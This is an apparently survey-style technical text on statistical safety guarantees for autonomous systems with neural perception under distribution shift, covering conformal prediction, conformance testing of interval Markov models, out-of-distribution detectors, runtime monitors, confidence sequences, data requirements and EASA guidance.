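Weighted conformal prediction can correct for a known change in the mix of conditions, provided that errors within each condition are distributed as before. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recorded runs were in fog, but half of all runs in operation will be. The method multiplies the weight of each foggy run by 5, the ratio of the new probability of fog to the old, and the weight of each clear run by about 0.56. The error limit is then the smallest value for which runs with errors at or below it hold the required share of the total weight, where the total includes the weight of the next run.

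Because the weights are unequal, these 1,000 runs estimate an average about as accurately as 360 runs from the new mix, by a common rule of thumb. With fewer foggy runs, each one needs a larger weight. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, the limit for a new foggy run is infinite if fewer than ten of the 1,000 runs are foggy. If none are foggy, the ratio is undefined and the two-worlds argument applies again.

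Even an upper limit on the ratio is useful. If no kind of run is more than five times as common in operation as in the data, no event can be more than five times as probable, so an accident probability of one in a million becomes at most five in a million. Adding a total variation distance of 0.001 would instead give a bound of about one in a thousand. However, the tighter bound requires that every condition met in operation also occurred with reasonable frequency in the process that produced the data.

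The ratios are easy to find for labelled weather, but not for images or for the states that a new controller visits. Estimating a ratio introduces error, which the guarantee must also account for.

### Families of environments

Engineers can list the environments that the guarantee should cover, rather than choose a distance. If the system fails in at most 0.1% of runs in clear air, 0.5% in rain and 4% in fog, it fails in at most 4% of runs for any mix of the three, even an unknown one, because an average never exceeds the largest value in it. To show with 95% confidence overall that the failure rate is below 1% in each of ten environments, engineers need 528 runs without a failure in each environment, compared with 299 for a single fixed mix.

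Engineers cannot test every condition in a continuous range, such as every density of fog, so they have to assume something about the conditions between those they test. They also have to choose the test points well. Zhao and colleagues cite *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, by Dutta, Caprio and colleagues, which addresses this second problem with active sampling, where the results so far determine where to test next. An imprecise neural network helps with this choice because it gives a range of predictions, which is wide for conditions about which the data provide little information.

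Other researchers build a set of possible distributions into the proof. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) defines a verification problem in which a neural network must meet its requirement for every input distribution in a given set. One application is noise with a known maximum size but an unknown distribution. Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, also allow the dependence between inputs to be uncertain. They assign probabilities to intervals without specifying how the probability is spread within each one, then propagate the intervals and their probabilities through the network's layers to get lower and upper bounds on the probability of safe behaviour.

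Unknown dependence between errors matters a lot for perception. If two cameras each miss an obstacle 10% of the time, both miss it in 1% of cases if their errors are independent, and in up to 10% if the same glare blinds both. A proof that allows any dependence must use the 10% figure. The method of Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues covers a single pass through a network, so a closed-loop proof would still have to track the uncertainty through the car's motion from step to step.

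### Where the radius comes from

The main objection to all ambiguity sets is that the original data do not determine their size. In the two worlds above, the same clear-weather recordings are compatible with both a small distance and a large one. A guarantee for every distribution within 0.02 is mathematically correct, but it does not apply if the true distance is 0.2.

In the monitoring experiments, Zhao and colleagues used runs from the shifted conditions to estimate the distance. For the robot arm, they took 800 runs from each set of conditions, fitted a smooth curve to each set of scores and measured the difference between the curves. This estimate is not an upper bound with a stated confidence. Engineers with 800 runs from the new conditions could calibrate an ordinary limit on those runs and would need no radius. Zhao and colleagues say they estimated the distance only to validate their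 algorithms, and that in practice it can serve as a tuning parameter, as in robust control.

Engineers can treat the radius as a parameter, compute the largest value at which the proof still succeeds, and prefer the design that tolerates more change. This value comes entirely from the original data, so they still need another reason to believe that the real change will be smaller.

Cauchois and colleagues propose a method, which they call heuristic, for estimating how much shift is plausible. Variation within the recordings can help. If a detector's miss rate changes little between twenty recorded days, it will probably change little on the next one, provided that day resembles the others. But data from twenty clear days provide no information about fog. Outside sources such as weather records can fill this gap. They may show that fog occurs during at most 2% of driving hours on a route,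 and an operator can reduce that share by keeping the cars parked when fog is forecast.

For a system designed in simulation, it is risky to measure the gap between simulated and real runs once and reuse it for later designs. One of the racing car's networks had a proof that it never hits the wall, but it crashed in all ten real runs. With 95% confidence, its true crash rate was at least 74%, so the total variation distance between the model and the real hallway was at least 0.74. For another network, which crashed once in ten runs, the same calculation gives a distance of at least 0.005. The hallway, the car and the reflections were the same in both cases, but a gap measured with the second network would have been a very poor guide to the first.

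Crash counts also give only a lower bound on the distance between the simulated and real distributions. To get an upper bound for a single score, such as the smallest distance to the wall, engineers could compare the observed distributions of simulated and real scores. Even with unlimited simulation, they would need about 740 real runs to estimate the real probability of staying within any given limit to within 0.05 at 95% confidence. If all 740 runs were safe, those runs alone would bound the crash rate at about 0.4%. Measuring the gap is therefore useful only if the result also applies to other designs.

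A gap in the sensor is more likely to carry over than a gap in whole runs, since the controller does not determine how a metal door reflects a ray at a given angle. Ivanov and colleagues repeated their simulations with five LiDAR rays missing at random near the corner, and the results resembled the real runs with uncovered surfaces:

| Network | Safe runs in simulation with missing rays | Safe real runs |
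|---|---|---|
| First | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| Second | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| Third | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| Fourth | 83% | 9 of 10 |

One simple change to the sensor model put the four networks in roughly the right order, which no single distance between whole runs could have done. The type of change matters more than its size. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) models the same car with uniform noise on every LiDAR distance, but noise of a few centimetres would never make a wall look like open space, no matter how many runs were simulated. However, Ivanov and colleagues chose the missing rays after seeing the scans that led to crashes, so the agreement shows that the sensor fault explains the crashes, but not that anyone could have predicted them from the original model.

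## Testing a verified model against new conditions

Engineers also need data from the new conditions, because they cannot tell from the original recordings how much the new conditions differ. Before using a verified car in another city, for example, they can drive it there for a few days with a safety driver, label the images with the true positions, and compare the network's error rates with those in the old proof. If the new rates lie within the ranges that the model checker used, the old bound on accidents also holds in the new city.

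Peper and colleagues build an interval Markov decision process (IMDP) from data in one environment and compute the lowest probability of safety that it permits. They then use labelled data from a second environment to estimate the probability that the error rates there lie inside the model's intervals.

### A probability for each cell

In each cell of the state space, every possible perception output has an unknown probability. The researchers start with a prior, a distribution that represents their belief about these probabilities before they see the new data. Their prior is uniform, meaning it treats all combinations of probabilities as equally likely. They then use the new data to update the prior to a posterior, which represents their belief afterward. Both are Dirichlet distributions, a standard choice for probabilities that add up to 1, so the update requires only addition. The researchers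 start with a count of one for each output, which represents the uniform prior, and add the counts from the new data.

In the paper's example, a cell of the mountain-car problem has 11 possible ranges of position error. The 28 new observations fall into four of these ranges, with counts of 3, 7, 11 and 7. The posterior therefore has the values 4, 8, 12 and 8 for those four ranges and 1 for each of the other seven. The researchers draw many sets of probabilities from this posterior. The cell's conformance is the share of draws in which every probability lies inside its IMDP interval, and the environment's conformance is the median over all cells.

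Conformance depends on the amount of data as well as on the similarity of the environments. Suppose a detector missed 50 of 1,000 obstacles in the old environment, which gives a 95% interval from 0.037 to 0.065 for the miss rate. If it misses 5 of 100 in the new environment, the observed rate is the same, but the conformance is only 0.48. If it misses 50 of 1,000 there, the conformance is 0.96. A low value can therefore mean either a real change or too few new images. More data from the old environment can also lower the conformance, because it narrows the interval.

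### Waypoints and a mountain car

In the first case study, a simulated agent has to come within 2 units of a waypoint in fewer than 100 steps without hitting a barrier. It knows its own position but sees the waypoint only through noise, which decreases as the agent gets closer. The researchers divided the area into 576 cells and collected 200 estimates in each. With $\delta = 0.05$, the model guarantees a success probability of 0.69 from the farthest starting point they checked and 0.84 from the nearest.

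They then recorded 1,000 runs in each of 14 environments. Four had the original noise, and ten had a constant offset added to the estimates:

| Offset | Successful runs | Conformance |
|---|---|---|
| None (four environments) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0.00 |
| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0.00 |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0.00 |

The other seven shifted environments also scored 0.00. Peper and colleagues point out that many thresholds, such as 0.5, would separate the two groups perfectly.

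But these shifts were very large. The goal has a radius of 2 units, so an agent that aims 2.45 units away from the waypoint will often miss the goal. Anyone who watched a few dozen runs would have noticed the problem without computing a posterior. The researchers excluded smaller offsets because they could not tell whether those environments were outside the model. They counted an environment as outside only if its success rate was clearly below 0.58, the lowest value possible under the model. Engineers most need a test for moderate shifts, such as an offset of 1 unit, which might leave most runs successful and still push many error rates out of their intervals. The experiment doesn't show how the method would score such a shift.

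The threshold of 0.5 is also unreliable. In a smaller test of different cell sizes, apparently without any shift, the conformance was between 0.31 and 0.46, so the threshold would have rejected the model even in its own environment.

The second case study uses Mountain Car with noisy images. The researchers collected 100 position estimates in each of 1,008 cells and report a guaranteed success probability of 0.9991 from two starting states. In one, the car is 0.25 units from the goal and already at top speed, so it needs only about four steps, far fewer than in the usual task, where it starts at rest in the valley. The 50 validation runs used the same image noise as before. The researchers didn't test the method on shifted images, so the only evidence that it detects a shift comes from the waypoint task, which has no camera.

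In both studies, a smaller $\delta$ widened the intervals, which raised conformance and lowered the guaranteed safety. A model with very wide intervals would conform to almost any environment but would provide almost no safety guarantee.

### From single cells to the whole model

The theorem for new environments requires the posterior probability that the entire new system lies inside the IMDP. The median conformance across cells doesn't measure this, because almost half of the cells could have zero conformance without affecting it. If a detector failed completely between 10 and 20 metres and worked as before everywhere else, the median over a 200-metre approach would stay high.

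Peper and colleagues call the minimum over cells a conservative alternative, but they prefer the median because cells with few observations have very low scores. Even the minimum overstates the probability that all cells conform, which the theorem requires. The calculation treats the posteriors of different cells as independent, so that probability is the product of the cells' individual conformance probabilities. If each of 50 cells has a conformance of 0.7, the product is about two in a hundred million. For the whole model to reach 0.95, each cell would need about 0.999.

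The requirement is stricter than necessary for safety, since a rate slightly outside its interval in a cell the system rarely visits has almost no effect on the risk. Engineers could instead draw complete sets of error rates from the posterior, run the model checker on each set, and count how often the system is safe enough. Checking the waypoint model takes about 15 seconds, so a thousand draws would take a little over four hours. Peper and colleagues suggest a simpler improvement for future work, concentrating validation on the states that most affect the safety calculation.

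A posterior probability also differs from the confidence in a PAC bound, which holds whatever the true error rates are. A posterior of 95% is a degree of belief that depends on the prior. In the example with 28 observations, the uniform prior gives the seven error ranges that never occurred a combined probability of 18% on average. The theorem presents its outer probability as a probability over new datasets, but the calculation produces a degree of belief given one dataset, so the result is not a PAC bound.

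The guarantee for the original environment has a gap as well. The algorithm divides $\delta$ among the possible perception outputs but not among the cells. The intervals within each cell are all correct with 95% confidence, but with 1,008 cells, about 50 could contain a wrong interval. The proof in the appendix assumes without proof that all intervals are correct at once. Dividing $\delta$ among the cells too would fix this. For an output that occurs in half of 100 observations, the margin on each side would grow from about 0.14 to 0.21, which would probably weaken the safety bound noticeably. The algorithm also computes intervals only for outputs that occurred in the training data, although a new environment may well produce others.

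### When to rebuild the model

If the new error rates lie inside the old intervals, the model's safety guarantee holds in the new environment, regardless of how engineers chose those intervals. All the evidence about the new environment comes from the new labelled images, which engineers could instead use to build a new model.

If all the confidence intervals computed from the new data lie inside the old ones, the old proof applies to the new conditions with a PAC guarantee. But rebuilding the model from the new intervals gives a safety bound at least as good, because the new model permits fewer possibilities. Reusing the old model saves computing time, about two minutes for the waypoint task, but requires just as much data.

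The 1,000 runs in each matching environment are worth even more as a direct test. Since all of them succeeded, they show with 99% confidence that the success rate is above 99%, whereas the model guarantees only 0.58. (The direct result covers only the starting position of those runs.)

Reuse makes more sense when a proof takes days or when engineers have to check many requirements. In those cases, they should verify the system with wider ranges than the data demand. Suppose a proof shows that the emergency brake is safe enough for any miss rate up to 0.10, although the observed rate is 0.05. If the detector misses 10 obstacles in 200 images from the new city, the 95% upper limit is 0.083 and the old proof applies. The same 200 images could not show that the rate lies in the narrower range from 0.037 to 0.065. The wide range serves as a perception contract because engineers choose it based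 on what the controller tolerates.

The scores for single cells also show where perception has changed, so engineers know which images to collect or which part of the network's training to improve.

### Known conditions in any order

Engineers need no new data if only the order of conditions is new. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* gives a general proof rule that covers every sequence of conditions that engineers have measured separately, and uses it to derive a bound for bright and dark periods in any order.

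For each condition, the method computes a summary of one block of steps. The summary gives the probability of failure from each starting state and the probabilities of the states at the end of the block. To cover any order, the researchers look for a restriction on the starting distribution with two properties. Whichever condition comes next, the block fails with probability at most $\beta$. And if the block does not fail, the distribution at its end satisfies the restriction again, so the argument applies to the next block. The probability of failure within $k$ blocks is then at most

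$$1-(1-\beta)^k .$$

The paper illustrates this with two states. A block fails with probability 0.2 if it starts in the first state and 0.1 if it starts in the second. The restriction is that neither state has a probability above 0.7. In the worst case, the system starts in the first state with probability 0.7, and the block fails with probability $0.7\times0.2+0.3\times0.1=0.17$. The paper gives 0.15, which is slightly too low. After a successful block, the probability of the first state is about 0.58 if it was 0.7 at the start, and about 0.37 if it was 0.3, so the restriction still holds. The probability that at least one of two blocks fails is therefore at most $1-0.83^2\approx0.31$.

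To find a restriction for a real model, the researchers guess a value of $\beta$ and require the next block to fail with probability at most $\beta$ in every known condition. A solver checks whether this restriction still holds after a successful block, and if it doesn't, the researchers try a larger $\beta$. This search gave $\beta=0.306$, the value in TaxiNet's bound for changing light. If the light is always bright and the plane starts well, $\beta$ can be as low as 0.01, although this still gives a bound of 0.63 over 100 blocks.

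The results for the simulated racing car depend on the kinds of track segment:

| Segments allowed | Bound for one segment | Bound for four segments |
|---|---|---|
| Left, right and straight | 0.74 | 0.995 |
| Right and straight | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Straight only | 0 | 0 |

On straight segments, the model never fails from the permitted starts, so the guarantee has no time limit. The rule is loose for routes with turns. For four right turns from a good start, a direct calculation gives a failure probability of 0.069, far below the rule's 0.43, partly because the rule also allows much worse starts.

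The method's main advantage for long sequences is speed. Computing the summaries for TaxiNet took 80 seconds, and combining them took almost no time. An ordinary model checker took 482 seconds for a single sequence of 64 bright blocks.

Each condition has to last for a whole block. The analysis doesn't cover a cloud that passes in the middle of a block, and it covers dusk only if engineers measure dusk as a separate condition. The researchers leave gradual changes to future work. The racing car's controller also receives the correct track segment type at every step, as if it had a perfect detector. The researchers warn against taking the computed failure probabilities too literally.

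### Alarms for unfamiliar images

Engineers can install an out-of-distribution detector for conditions that nobody listed. This program raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data, and the car can then stop or hand over control.

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) uses conformal prediction to detect inputs that differ from the training data. Neural networks trained on ordinary images score each new image for strangeness, and the detector compares that score with the scores of held-out images. If it raises an alarm whenever a score is among the highest 1%, about 1% of ordinary frames cause a false alarm. At ten frames a second, that is about one false alarm every ten seconds, so the detector combines evidence from several successive frames. In the CARLA simulator, where heavy rain disturbed the distance estimates, the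 detector produced very few false alarms and detected the rain in less than a second.

A one-second delay may be too long, because a car moving at 20 metres per second covers 20 metres in that time, and a detector running at ten frames a second could miss an obstacle ten times. Requiring evidence from more frames reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay.

The conformal guarantee limits false alarms in familiar conditions but not missed alarms in unfamiliar ones, because the held-out images contain no information about unfamiliar conditions. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (2018) tested a real robot car in an unfamiliar building and found that the likelihood scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped considerably. With such scores, any threshold that catches most unfamiliar images also rejects many familiar ones.

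Prashant and Easwaran (2022), in *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, put a PAC bound on the detection error. They use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. They set conformal limits on these numbers, sample from the distribution the autoencoder learned, and count violations of the limits. From the count they derive a bound $\varepsilon$ that holds with confidence $1-\delta$, and they check this bound on CARLA images. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) pursues similar guarantees for controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

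Any bound on how often a detector misses unfamiliar conditions depends on where the test samples come from. Unfamiliar images can come from many different distributions, so a detector that recognises 99% of rainy images may recognise none taken through a scratched lens. If fog occurs in 2% of runs and the detector raises the alarm in time in 90% of those, fog adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the risk, provided that stopping after an alarm is safe. But engineers need foggy recordings to establish the 90% figure, and with enough of these they could include fog in the proof.

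How strange an image looks is also not a reliable sign of how dangerous it is. For example, if a knock turns the camera by two degrees, the images still show an ordinary road, but every estimate of the car's heading is wrong.

### Monitors for the assumptions of a proof

A more direct check is to monitor the assumptions that the proof uses. Because no single monitor can observe all of them, *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) divides them into parts that separate monitors can check, then combines the monitors' confidence values into one. Suppose one monitor reports 95% confidence that the road friction is within the assumed range, and another reports 90% confidence that the sensor noise is. If both values are accurate, both assumptions hold with probability at least 0.85, and with probability 0.855 if they are independent.

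An assumption can fail without causing an accident, since proofs usually rely on stronger assumptions than safety requires. A monitor that stops the car at every violation would therefore make some unnecessary stops. The paper's first theorem accounts for this by bounding the probability of safety even when assumptions fail.

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) predicts whether the current run will violate the requirement, without checking the proof's assumptions. It tests this method on two lane-keeping controllers in CARLA that earlier offline verification had shown to fail on some runs. The method can warn of an accident before it happens, but its error bound requires calibration runs from the same conditions as the current run. A change in conditions can therefore invalidate both the bound and the proof.

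*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that tests a verified model's predictions one step at a time. The monitor uses the model to predict the next state, observes what happens, and updates an interval for how closely the predicted distribution matches the real one. The interval contains the true value with high probability. A second version compares two models, which could help engineers decide whether to replace an old one. A third gives more weight to chosen parts of the behaviour, so a mismatch near an obstacle can count for more than one on an empty road.

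### Intervals for repeated inspection

If the correct answers become available during operation, engineers can keep updating the intervals of the IMDP and rerun the model checker. But ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, and a monitor inspects them repeatedly. Each inspection is another chance for an interval to miss the true rate. With ten evenly spaced inspections, the chance that at least one 95% interval misses it is about 19%, and this chance keeps growing with more inspections.

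In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove that for the common intervals, including Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson, there are true rates that at least one interval in an endless series is certain to miss. They find that most published methods for model checking with repeated sampling do not account for this, which invalidates the methods' proofs.

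The simplest remedy is to divide $\delta$ among the inspections, though the choice of division strongly affects the margin. Suppose engineers compute a Hoeffding interval after every 100 frames, with a total $\delta$ of 0.05. If each inspection gets half the share of the previous one, the margin never falls below 0.059, however many frames they collect. If the shares are inversely proportional to the square of the inspection number, the margin is 0.026 after 10,000 frames and continues to shrink. A single inspection after 10,000 frames would have given a margin of 0.014.

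A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, updated after each sample, that all contain the true miss rate with joint probability at least $1-\delta$. Engineers can therefore check the interval after every sample without weakening the guarantee. In one construction, a gambler bets against each possible miss rate $q$, starting with a capital of 1 for each. Before each frame, he uses the earlier frames to assign probabilities to a miss and a detection. After the frame, his capital is multiplied by the probability he gave to the actual result, divided by that result's probability under $q$. If $q$ is the true rate, the bets are fair, so the probability that his capital ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The interval contains every $q$ for which his capital has stayed below $1/\delta$.

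Kueffner and colleagues tested 20 methods on standard model-checking problems. Their best one bounds the value that the model checker needs instead of bounding each transition probability. On average, it used 1.3 times as many samples as whichever method was best on each problem. The one earlier method that they consider sound used 50 times as many. In these tests, the program could generate new samples whenever it needed them, which a car on the road cannot do.

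Even an efficient test takes time to detect a change. Suppose the proof allows a miss rate of up to 0.05, and the rate in a new city is 0.10 from the first frame. The test needs about 300 labelled frames before the gambler's capital against 0.05 reaches 20, and the detector misses about 30 obstacles over those frames. At a rate of 0.20, the test needs about 35 frames. These figures assume that the frames are independent.

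The delay is much longer if the change comes after a period of normal operation. Confidence sequences of this kind assume a constant rate, so old frames still count. If the detector missed 3% of obstacles in the first 10,000 frames and misses 10% after that, the overall average passes 5% only after another 4,000 frames. Engineers can restart the count at regular intervals, but each restart needs its own share of $\delta$ and discards data. Kueffner and colleagues list probabilities that change over time as future work. They also assume that engineers know which transitions are possible, but a new environment may add some.

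### Errors that no label reveals

Counting perception errors requires knowing the true values, which a car on the road usually doesn't. If it had a more accurate source for its position, it would already be using that source to steer.

Suppose a bent camera mount makes the lane-keeping car's position estimates 30 cm too far to the left. The controller steers right until the estimated distance from the lane centre is zero, so the log shows the car staying in the middle. Because the offset is constant, the estimates also change from frame to frame as the model predicts. A monitor that treats these estimates as the true state detects no error, although the car is 30 cm off centre. The images may look slightly unusual, but no more so than images of a road with a wider shoulder.

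A second sensor can reveal the offset if it does not share the fault. Satellite positioning or a LiDAR map would show the 30 cm offset, to within their own accuracy. A second camera on the same bent mount would not reveal it, because both cameras would have the same error.

Engineers can also label some frames afterwards. If the detector reports an obstacle at 30 metres, the obstacle must have been there at 60 metres too, so any earlier frame without it counts as a miss. But an obstacle that the detector never reports leaves no such label unless the car hits it. The miss rate calculated from these labels is therefore too low, because it omits the runs in which the detector performs worst. Correcting it requires people to check a random sample of complete recordings, including those in which the car reported nothing. These checks take days, so they can detect a lasting change in a fleet but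 cannot warn a car already in danger.

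## How much data a useful guarantee needs

A few hundred labelled frames can show that a detector has become twice as bad, but showing that failures are very rare takes far more data. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $\varepsilon$, engineers need about $3/\varepsilon$ independent trials without a failure. A rate of one in a hundred takes about 300 trials, and one in a billion takes about three billion. Aviation engineers commonly use one per billion flight hours as the limit for catastrophic failures. If each flight hour counts as one trial, ten thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 34 years to complete three billion trials.

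A single failure during the test raises the required number of trials from $3/\varepsilon$ to $4.7/\varepsilon$. A system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is half the permitted one, it completes $3/\varepsilon$ trials without a failure only 22% of the time. At a tenth of the permitted rate, it does so 74% of the time.

Kalra and Paddock, at RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that their death rate is no worse, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years at an average of 25 miles per hour, day and night. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same test for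 injuries would take 3.9 million miles without one, or about two months for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. Ten thousand cars could drive the 275 million miles in 46 days, but the result would apply only to the version of the software tested, and developers change the software often.

Engineers don't test conventional flight software for three billion hours either. They rely on a precise specification, a controlled development process and an argument that the program may contain no faults. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) calls this last idea "possible perfection" and considers it unrealistic for neural networks, because they have no full specification and their failures are too easy to find.

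### Growth with the number of state variables

Error models that count errors separately in each cell need data for every cell. Peper and colleagues divided their waypoint task into 576 cells, 24 along each of two axes, and collected 200 estimates in each. The same resolution and the same number of estimates per cell would require:

| State variables | Cells | Labelled estimates | Time at ten a second |
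|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 576 | 115,200 | 3.2 hours |
| 3 | 13,824 | 2.8 million | 3.2 days |
| 4 | 331,776 | 66 million | 77 days |
| 6 | 191 million | 38 billion | 121 years |

These figures are slightly too low, because more cells share $\delta$. To keep the intervals as narrow with four variables as with two, each cell would need about 80% more estimates.

The number of samples grows with the number of dimensions when each cell needs its own set, but some methods avoid this. Badings and colleagues needed only 3,200 wind samples for a drone with six state variables, because one set served all the cells. In the scenario approach, the number of samples depends on the number of adjustable coefficients. A polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients in two variables and 210 in six, so with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$ the requirement rises only from 4,382 samples to 43,382. Conformal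 prediction with one score for a whole run needs 19 runs for a 5% failure probability in any number of dimensions, although the resulting limit may be too loose for the proof.

Perception errors usually depend on the state, so engineers have to find the few state variables that affect them. Leaving out a variable cuts the data needed by a factor of 24 in this example, but if that variable affects the errors, the bound no longer holds in every state.

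### How a proof lowers the demand

When an accident requires several perception errors, perception can be far less reliable than the whole system. Suppose that a car records ten frames a second and hits an obstacle only after missing it in three frames in a row. Suppose also, as a worst case, that an obstacle is always ahead. If misses are independent, the probability of an accident within an hour is at most about $36{,}000\,\varepsilon^3$, where $\varepsilon$ is the miss rate. For a target of one in a billion, $\varepsilon$ has to be about 0.00003. Roughly 100,000 independent images without a miss would show this, whereas testing the accident rate directly would take three billion hours.

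The saving disappears if even a small share of misses cluster. At this rate, the detector misses about one frame an hour. If one miss in 10,000 starts a gap of three frames, perhaps because of glare, the car has an accident about every 10,000 hours, which is 100,000 times the permitted rate. Engineers would need about three billion misses to establish by counting that no more than one in a billion starts such a gap, and collecting them at one an hour would again take three billion hours.

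Counting therefore can't justify the independence assumption at this level. Engineers need a physical argument, such as that glare does not affect the second sensor. Bensalem and colleagues suggest that one failure rate for all inputs is enough if perception failures are unrelated to failures elsewhere in the system. Otherwise, the formal requirement should use a bound for the particular input that the system is processing.

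Limited exposure to dangerous situations also reduces the amount of data needed, because many errors occur where they do no harm. Oboril and colleagues calculated that an error rate of $10^{-5}$ corresponds to a million hours between collisions. Demonstrating that error rate would take about 300,000 independent error-free samples, while testing the collision rate directly would take three million collision-free hours. This saving holds only if errors are no more common in dangerous situations than elsewhere.

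### Using the same data for design and guarantee

Recordings usually have to be divided between designing a system and certifying it. Geng and colleagues, for example, needed one set of racing-car runs to choose the regions and another to set the error limits. Paccagnan and colleagues describe a method, Pick-to-Learn, that uses all the data for both design and certification.

The algorithm starts with a rough design and checks it against every sample. It puts the sample with the worst violation on a training list, computes a new design from the list, and checks again. It stops when the design meets the requirement for every sample that is not on the list. If the list then contains $k$ of the $N$ samples, the failure rate of the design is at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$, where $\varepsilon$ solves

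$$\binom{N}{k}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-k} \;=\; \frac{\delta}{N}\sum_{i=k}^{N-1}\binom{i}{k}(1-\varepsilon)^{i-k} .$$

The unused samples serve as a test set, since the algorithm would have produced the same design without them. But they provide weaker evidence than fresh samples because the algorithm processed them before excluding them. With $N = 1{,}000$ samples, $k = 10$ of them used, and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 0.022, whereas 990 fresh samples without a failure would give a bound of 0.003.

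However, engineers who split the 1,000 samples in half have only 500 fresh ones for testing, rather than 990. If a design made from 500 samples also depends on ten of them, it fails on about 2% of new samples on average. It would then fail on about ten of the other 500, which gives an upper bound of 0.034 on its failure rate.

Paccagnan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vibrating system with two state variables. From 2,000 simulated end states, they computed a region that should contain future end states. At 99% confidence, the chance of ending outside it was at most 3.4% on average. Conformal prediction needed a region about 13% larger for the same guarantee, even with the best of nine ways to split the data.

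For a drone flying in turbulence, Pick-to-Learn used 50 recorded wind sequences to guarantee a success probability above 64% on average, compared with 38% for an interval Markov decision process built from the same data. Pick-to-Learn also used an interval model to design the controller, but its guarantee does not require the intervals to contain the true probabilities. Gusts within a flight may depend on each other, as long as the flights are independent.

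None of these experiments includes a camera or a perception network. In reachability analysis, the method could probably combine choosing regions and setting error limits into one step, which would free the runs now kept for the second step. It does not help with very rare failures. Even if the training list stays empty, the bound at 95% confidence is about $4.5/N$, which is 1.5 times the bound from a plain test. Engineers who try several design algorithms on the same data also have to divide $\delta$ among the algorithms.

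### Verified regions around data points

A test shows that a network is right for one input. A verification tool can sometimes prove that it is right for every input within a certain distance of that one. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (Walker and Lomuscio, 2024) calculates how much such proofs can improve a PAC bound. Let $p$ be the probability that a new input falls in the verified region, where the error is zero.

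The paper's example has 100 test inputs, an observed error rate of 5% and $\delta = 0.05$. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 0.122, so the true error rate is at most 0.172. According to the paper's tables, a region with $p = 0.21$ halves $\delta$ for a fixed bound, and also halves the bound for a fixed $\delta$. Only the first result follows from the paper's formulas. With $\delta$ fixed, the region reduces the margin by about a tenth, to roughly 0.11, as would about 25 more test inputs. The paper also states that halving the bound through ordinary testing takes 4,300% more test data, but 300% more is enough because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

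If random tests from across all inputs find no failures, the proven region doesn't improve the bound. Of 1,000 such tests, about 210 fall inside the region, where the proof already rules out failures. The other 790 limit the failure rate outside it to 0.0038, and since only 79% of inputs fall there, the overall limit is 0.003, the same as without the proof. Engineers gain only by drawing all their tests from outside the region. If 1,000 tests there find no failures, the overall limit falls to 0.0024. If a proof covered 99% of all inputs, testing only the remaining 1% would reduce the number of trials needed from three billion to 30 million.

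Proofs about images are unlikely to cover close to 99%, because a new photograph almost never lies within a tiny distance of an old one. In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, guidance for developers of autonomous vehicles, Khlaaf and Ryan add that the choice of neighbourhood is arbitrary and that nobody can list all future inputs. They doubt that such proofs support any clear safety claim. Walker and Lomuscio treat $p$ as known and did not measure it for a real network. They suggest estimating it from a separate sample, which requires more data.

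Regions of driving states seem more promising than regions of images. Near the lane centre, for example, no single estimate could violate the relaxed safety condition that Hsieh and colleagues used. A car spends most of its time there, so engineers could test mainly in the other states.

### What assurance bodies ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft in Europe. According to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*, it developed its first proposed guidelines for machine learning in a joint study with the Swiss company Daedalean, which defined a framework called "learning assurance". In a later document, quoted in Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021), the agency named the main challenge as guaranteeing that a system trained on samples performs adequately on unseen operational data. A PAC bound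 on the error with new data, known in machine learning as a generalisation bound, directly addresses this challenge if the samples are representative of operational data.

EASA then looked for practical ways to meet the requirement. It reports that a "generalisation guarantee" was one of three main topics in MLEAP, its research project on machine learning approval, and EASA (2023) lists "quantifiable guarantees" among the project's aims.

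The rules are still being drafted. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. In June 2026, the agency released a draft third issue of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft covers reinforcement learning and operations with no human present (EASA, 2026). The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE also formed a joint committee to write a process standard for machine learning in aviation (ARP6983/ED-324).

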